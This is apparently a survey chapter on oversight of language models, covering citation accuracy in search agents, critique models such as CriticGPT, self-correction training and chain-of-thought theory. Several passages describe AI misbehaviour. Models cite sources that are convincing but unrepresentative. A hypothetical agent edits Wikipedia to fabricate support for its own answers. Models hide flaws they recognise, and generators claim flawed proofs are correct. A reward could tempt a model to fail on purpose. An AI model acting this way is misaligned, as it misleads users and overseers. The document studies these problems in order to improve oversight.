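On TruthfulQA, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful. Plain Gopher, with no search engine, was truthful 31% of the time. Some of Gopher's advantage came from giving uninformative answers more often. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was nearly the same, at 21% for Gopher and 22% for GopherCite.

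When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also stated that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence. Raters accepted both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true.

Menick and colleagues argue that the format encourages such answers. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that answers truthfully has little to quote. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is true, but supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations.

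WebGPT improved on the test where GopherCite did not. One plausible reason is that WebGPT's raters also judged how trustworthy the sources were, whereas GopherCite used whatever Google returned. The two systems also had different underlying models, search engines and training questions, so this is a guess.

An accurate quotation can also mislead. For example, a single study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it warned that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources people find convincing even if they did not fairly represent the evidence, and that there were already signs of this. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, which may discourage readers from checking it. As a remedy, both teams suggested debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

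Nor does a citation show how the model arrived at its answer. GopherCite wrote the answer first and the quotation second, so the probability of the whole response was

P(answer, quotation) = P(answer) × P(quotation | answer)

where every term also depends on the question and the retrieved text. The quotation may be one the model found to fit an answer it already favoured. Menick and colleagues say plainly that their method does not guarantee faithfulness in this sense. WebGPT collected its quotations first, which makes them more likely to have shaped the answer, but GPT-3 could still have favoured an answer before it began to search.

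### Citations in current research agents

Web search is now standard in the major commercial models, and their developers also offer "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. These reports often cite pages that do not support their claims. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited public search engines and research agents and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% and that answers to debatable questions were often one-sided.

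Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. A program extracted each citation and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
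| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who sees that a linked page is about the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is sound. A page counted as a failure if it didn't mention the claim, even when the claim was true, so the low scores do not mean that the claims were false. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover.

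More searching made the citations worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mix up which claim came from which source when they have to combine so many.

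Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. But in Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all of a search's results at once made mistakes in 62%. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose in the main agent, which puts the report together. Roughly a third of that agent's errors were claims with no support in its notes, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

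These figures are approximate, because they come from an automated judge that matched human verdicts on 76% of a 50-sentence sample. But based on them, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes. The researchers told the main agent not to use uncited information, and gave it passages from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points. This made the reports easier to check, but their quality was otherwise no better or worse.

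*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a similar benefit from showing a small model more of the original text. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. The longer excerpts did not help the model find more relevant evidence, because that depended on the search.

Some agents also cite pages that do not exist. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited an invented link as the source of a method for counting bus passengers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked more than 53,000 links from ten models and agents that are now a generation or more old. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of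 old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents together and 4.8% for the ordinary models with search.

WebGPT could not have made this mistake, because its program saved a reference only after finding the quoted text on a page. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. Links to pages that don't support the claim are far more common than broken links, however, and much harder to check for.

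### The dispute over giving models a browser

Some people in the AI safety community thought WebGPT should not have been built. In their view, reinforcement learning on the live web rewards a model for acting independently where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise. They accepted that a model based on GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous, but they worried that the project would encourage others to build more capable web agents, and that the profits from these would speed up AI development.

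Nakano and colleagues had described a version of this risk. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would strengthen this behavior if it ever occurred by chance. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so it could not do this directly. The team argued that developers should meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

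Hilton takes the objection seriously but considers it weak. The more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. Restrictions would therefore have to be severe to make much difference, and that would greatly hinder research. Working with weak models now also reveals problems while the stakes are low, and gives organisations practice in assessing and monitoring risks.

The critics replied that if even a little access is dangerous, that is a reason to accept the drawbacks of restricting it. They also thought that partial restrictions help, for example by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. Defenders of WebGPT answered that the main danger comes from a model's intelligence. A less intelligent model with a browser can do as much useful work as a more intelligent one without one, and they considered the less intelligent model safer.

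Hilton acknowledges a stronger form of the objection, which is that there may be a period when AI systems can do serious damage but cannot yet escape from an isolated test environment, and habits formed earlier could make that period more dangerous. He does not find this persuasive, but he says researchers should think carefully before training models on tasks that, unlike WebGPT's read-only task, require real side effects, such as changing something on a website.

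WebGPT's impact also depends on what others would have done without it. Facebook's AI researchers had published a chatbot that used a search engine about six months earlier, and Google's LaMDA, which learned to send its own search queries, appeared at about the same time as WebGPT. The critics pointed out that Facebook's chatbot only wrote a query and received documents, whereas WebGPT chose its own path through the web. Even so, developers would probably have given language models such a useful tool soon anyway. Hilton makes a narrower claim for the project's distinct contribution, saying he would not have expected a team interested only in capabilities to put nearly as much work into human feedback.

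## Models that criticise their own work

A critique points out what may be wrong with an answer, such as a fact missing from a summary or a bug in a program. OpenAI first trained models to write critiques so that people would notice more flaws and give better feedback during training. Other researchers had models criticise their own answers and then revise them. On reasoning problems this often failed, because models could not tell which of their answers were wrong. It worked much better once developers trained models on reliable judgements of which answers were right.

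### Helping people find flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting mentioned only a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary left out the video game, and the revised summary included it.

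A single model learned to write summaries, critiques and revisions by imitating people. It also learned to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summaries, people found flaws in 54% of them working alone and 78% with critiques.

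People may accept critiques that are wrong, so a longer list of flaws is not necessarily better. The team therefore asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and to record it. Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers with critiques found it 45% of the time. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Many of them were minor, however, and the task was not very hard, since a person can judge a summary in about ten minutes.

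The evidence that critiques improved the summaries was weaker. Only large models could improve their summaries by revising them. Critiques seemed to help with revision only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better with a similar amount of computing.

### Flaws a model recognises but does not state

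A critic can warn people only about flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's ability to generate a good answer, to recognise a flawed one and to state the flaw. To put all three on one scale, they measured the quality of the summaries that each ability would produce:

- For generating, they took the average quality of the model's summaries.
- For recognising, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it thought less likely to contain a flaw.
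- For stating, the model wrote two summaries and a critique of each. A person judged how serious each critique was, and the summary with the less serious one was the winner.

One measure of quality was how often the chosen summary beat a random pick from the same set. With N summaries, a perfect judge would score

1/N × 1/2 + (1 − 1/N) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2N)

because the two picks are the same summary with probability 1/N, which counts as half a win. For two summaries the highest possible score is 75%.

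Models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at stating what was wrong with it, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. For example, a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries were often flawed, and correctly predict that a new summary by that writer was flawed without identifying a specific error.

On a logic puzzle, recognising flaws again worked better than stating them, but stating them worked better when the task was adding six-digit numbers. The method gives stating an advantage on the addition task, because a program checks each critique and counts a lucky guess as a success.

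OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) takes the gap to mean that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". This would be a serious problem for oversight, because people who rely on critiques would keep rewarding answers with flaws the model hasn't pointed out. But the example of writing style shows that some of the gap may come from statistical clues, in which case the model has no explanation to give.

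### CriticGPT and bugs in programs

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of programs that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir2". The team's critic, CriticGPT, pointed out this kind of loophole.

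CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Knowing about a real bug made the critiques easier to rank, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

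Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same programs, typically for about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Someone had already noticed every bug in this second set, so the test doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

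CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivial matters. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. The team could adjust this balance without retraining, by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

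reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A higher c selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques. These reviews did not cover more problems than CriticGPT did by itself, so the contractors helped mainly by removing wrong or unimportant claims.

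The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, CriticGPT clearly helped identify answers that were worth reviewing again.

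McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data and so the model. This is plausible, but the new model could also learn any mistakes that a critic consistently leads raters to make.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Anthropic had meanwhile put critiques to use without a person reading each one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of which replies were harmful. They began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The rest of the process has three steps:

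1. A fixed instruction tells the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
2. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the hacking.
3. The program repeats the critique and revision, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

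The team collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and ordinary helpful replies. In a second stage, this model wrote pairs of replies, and another model chose the less harmful reply in each pair according to one of the principles. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

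After the critique stage alone, the assistant was less harmful than the original helpful model but also less helpful. It was more harmful than an assistant trained with RLHF, using human labels of harm, to be both helpful and harmless. After the second stage, crowdworkers judged it less harmful than both of these models, with little loss of helpfulness. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which the RLHF assistant often did.

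That comparison put the older assistant at a disadvantage. The older assistant was trained on the choices of workers who had simply picked the less harmful reply, which tended to reward evasion. In the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained the objection. So part of the apparent improvement over human feedback comes from a change in what raters were looking for.

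Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking the model to revise its reply without writing one. Writing a critique first made small models' revised replies less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revised replies were generally better than the originals. The instruction to remove harmful content seems to have been enough for large models, so their critiques are poor evidence of why they changed a reply. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

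### Self-Refine and the trouble with reasoning problems

The same loop can serve purely to improve performance. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, give feedback on it and write a new draft, for up to four rounds and with no extra training. Each new draft depends on the whole history:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, x is the task, the y's are drafts and the f's are the feedback on them. In one example, a draft program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and the program should use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next draft does.

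Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks when models criticised and revised their own work. When GPT-4 had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, the share it included rose from 15% to 45%. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none.

On grade-school mathematics, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback found no problems in 94% of the solutions. The gain was more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, so the models could often correct mistakes but seldom detect them.

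Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Some earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested it with and without that help, on grade-school mathematics and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

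| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, no outside feedback | Stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The figures in the last column could arise without any skill at correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 guessed among the other four whenever its first answer was wrong, without repeating a guess, two more guesses would correct half of its errors. Its accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

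Without access to the correct answers, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some of the lost accuracy came from the wording of the request, since Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems whether or not there were any. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy in mathematics fell by half a percentage point in the first round, compared with 3.5 under their default prompt. They tested most models on only 200 questions, so differences this small are uncertain, but none of the prompts they tried for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 improved accuracy.

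"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from an unclear first prompt. In a task where the model had to write text using a list of concepts, the original prompt did not clearly require it to include every concept, and the feedback then pointed out the missing ones. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and adding self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

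Having several copies of a model criticise one another worked less well than taking a majority vote over the same number of separate responses. Three copies debating for two rounds, which takes nine responses, solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 88.2% for the vote.

### When revising an answer helps

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a model's first answers are right with probability a, and it repairs a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

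(1 − a) × f − a × b

If a model is right 95% of the time and can repair half of its errors, it gains 2.5 percentage points, provided it leaves every right answer alone. Making 2.6% of its right answers wrong would cancel that gain. More accurate models therefore have to recognise more reliably which answers to leave alone.

On some tasks, flaws are easy to see in the text. A model can check a draft against a list of required words, or notice that a reply explains how to hack a network. But a wrong line in a mathematical solution can look just like a right one. Models can still correct such mistakes with reliable outside information, such as the results of running a program on test cases. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this research, also found that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, but it found no successful case in general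 tasks where the feedback came only from prompting a model. It reported that large-scale training could teach self-correction.

### Training a model to correct itself

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to show it examples of corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then developed a method called SCoRe. They tested the models on the same 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used for its process reward model. After a model's first attempt, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found.

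| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the problems. SCoRe corrected only slightly more wrong answers than the untrained model did, and its advantage on the second attempt came mainly from changing far fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

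Imitation failed for two reasons. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones and was worse at correcting them. Trained models also learned to leave their first attempt almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the first problem, because the model practises on its own mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues found that it did not fix the second. A model can earn just as much reward in training by getting the first attempt right and repeating it.

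SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This teaches it to treat the attempts separately. In the second stage, it earns reward for both attempts, plus a bonus on the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

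This bonus could encourage a model to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. With α = 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. This does not appear to have happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to answer in one attempt reached 61.8%, so correction gained SCoRe 2.6 points and used about twice the computing per question. With the total fixed at 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions with one correction each raised it by 10.5.

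A model trained with SCoRe receives no outside feedback when it answers a question. But during training, a program compared every attempt with the correct answer, which gave the model reliable feedback for learning when to revise.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and honest self-grading

A mathematical proof often has no final answer for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model, the verifier, to judge proofs. Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier then learned to list the problems in a proof and score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its own score and s the expert's.

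This reward still allowed a verifier to give a bad proof the right score while describing problems that did not exist, much as CriticGPT invented bugs. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate. Those grades came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than new grades from experts would have been.

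Next, the team trained a generator to write proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof and m is the grade for its written self-assessment. If the format is wrong, the reward is 0. With m = 1, the possible outcomes include these:

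| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that cannot find a proof gets more reward for saying so than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. It gets the most reward for finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes, since a correct proof scores far higher than an acknowledged failure.

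As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to catch in one reading, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each proof many times. Even if one reading has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent readings will almost certainly catch it. The meta-verifier filtered out invented problems, and the results became new training labels for the verifier. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Repeated reading does not help with a type of error the verifier never recognises, although the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

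For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs using the critiques, until a proof passed all 64 checks or for at most 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier. The team also reported that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with a single attempt, but those proofs were graded using critiques from the model's own verifier, which it had been trained to satisfy.

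The competition results show that critique and revision can support very strong reasoning when the critic is good. It is unclear how much the reward for honest self-grading contributed, because the team published no results for a generator trained without it. The method also used a lot of computation, including 4,096 critiques of the first 64 proofs.

In 2026, Fan and colleagues trained a verifier by rewarding only its verdicts, and it still learned to find wrong steps. A separate reward for accurate criticism is therefore not always necessary in mathematics. Xie and colleagues found that a single checklist score created an incentive for endless rechecking. DeepSeek's reward avoids this because the generator gains nothing from a longer self-assessment unless it is also more accurate.

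When DeepSeek's model could not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. A mathematician reading such a proof would know where to look first, which is the help Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques to give. But training treated the model's assessment of its proof as honest if it agreed with the verifier, so when the verifier accepted a false proof, the generator earned the full reward for calling it correct.

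## Why writing out steps helps a model compute

Process supervision, decomposition and critiques give a judge written work to examine, but writing the work out can raise a model's accuracy even if nobody examines it. Cobbe and colleagues' model solved about four times as many grade-school problems when it wrote out its steps. The writing itself may therefore explain some of the link between oversight and performance.

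One explanation starts from how language models compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the network passes the text so far through the whole stack once. In each layer, every position in the text can take in information from earlier positions, combine it and pass the result up to the next layer. A longer text gives the network more positions to process side by side, but no more layers. The argument then runs as follows:

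1. For each token it produces, a transformer can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers.
2. Some problems require more operations in sequence as they get longer.
3. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from a result that an earlier pass reached.
4. A model that writes steps can therefore solve problems that it could not solve by answering immediately.

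### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups two at a time. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap would produce this record:

| Positions swapped | Where the ball is |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so each is easy to compute. A model that answers immediately has to work out the final position from the whole list of swaps in a single pass. It cannot just count how often each position appears, because the order matters. For example, if the first and third swaps trade places, the ball ends up in position 3.

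A network could find the ball faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time. It would work out where each pair sends all five cups, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for six swaps and ten for a thousand, so a network with dozens of layers might handle quite a long list in one pass. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

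### What the theorems prove

To find out whether some cleverer method avoids this limit, researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the number of operations in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count.

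William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The cup problem is probably not in TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow in depth in proportion to log n, as they do in the method of combining pairs. If a transformer could solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, but complexity theorists widely believe they differ.

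Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much written steps add. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the input:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, the class that needs very little memory |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite automaton can do |
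| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cup problem fits this description, with the ball's position as the state, so one written step per swap is enough. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It includes finding out whether a driver can get from one place to another in a city of one-way streets. A transformer probably cannot do this in one pass if the city can be of any size.

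The last row of the table follows from two bounds:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME*(t² + n²)

Here CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t operations, and the asterisk means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the first part by constructing a transformer that carries out one operation of the machine for each token it writes. The second part holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer, though more slowly. Taken together over all polynomial t, the sets on the left make up P, and so do the sets on the right, so the sets in the middle must as well.

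*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result with a construction that is easier to picture. A transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each token records the output of one gate. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", the model first writes "not x₁", then looks up that value and x₂ and writes the value of the whole expression. Each written value enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again, however deep the circuit is.

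Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain adds so little. For an input of n = 1,000 symbols, a chain of log₂ n tokens is about 10 tokens long. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 chains, so a wide circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one in which each token follows correctly from the ones before. A thousand such tokens can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, far too many to examine at once.

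### The conditions on these theorems

The claim that one pass cannot solve the cup problem depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treats as unproved. Long-standing conjectures in this field are sometimes false. Researchers had used the exponential-time hypothesis, a different assumption about which problems are hard, since 1999, but OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes.

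Li and colleagues need the conjecture only for transformers whose precision increases with the length of the input. They prove that if a transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits after every operation, as real models do, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that the cup problem is outside AC⁰.

The results about what a transformer can do with written steps are a less reliable guide to real models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalising activations, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. More importantly, these theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what a transformer can do in one pass against the performance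 of trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy.

A model can fail as predicted, but for a different reason. In the same study, small transformers could not learn to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, even on their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that training got stuck, because a limit on what the network can express would not explain the failure.

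### Experiments with and without written steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five items, a general version of the cup problem. The models could solve the task when they wrote out steps, but without them their accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five options.

Written steps also give a model more information during training, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained models to predict the same intermediate results without letting them write the results down and read them back. These models could not solve the task well. They did much better at adding up numbers and taking the remainder after division by seven, where the order does not matter and a network can do most of the work in parallel. This is good evidence that the improvement came from feeding the results back.

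*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can compute in a single pass. The hardest task was to combine a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without written steps, a two-layer network kept track of about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. With a written result after every rotation, a four-layer network was right every time, up to the longest series tested, 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced its finished steps with meaningless filler, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

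The results for large models fit the theory less well. The team described the same task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. After four rotations, the model found the final orientation 62% of the time when it could reason in writing and at most 3% of the time when it could not. Four rotations should not require more layers than a 32-billion-parameter model has. The model also scored at most 3% on two easier versions of the task that a shallow circuit can solve. It had probably never learned to solve such problems in one pass, whether or not it had enough layers to do so.

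Results on ordinary mathematics have the same ambiguity. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME with filler, accuracy fell by 82 percentage points, but the model had been trained to reason at length, so answering at once was unfamiliar. *MATH* problems give a finer comparison. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered immediately solved 45.5% of the problems with the fewest equations and 15.4% of those with the most. With written steps, it solved between 82% and 88% regardless of the number of equations. A limit on sequential work would produce this pattern, but the number of equations is a crude measure of sequential work, and problems with many equations may be harder in other ways.

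### Facts that rarely appear together

A second explanation is that writing out steps lets a model connect facts that seldom appear together in its training text. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that has to describe the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries usually name the capital, and pages about cities usually describe the climate, but a page about a country seldom describes the climate of its capital. The model will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text often links France to Paris and Paris to an oceanic climate.

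In terms of probability, suppose A affects B and B affects C, and A has no other influence on C. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

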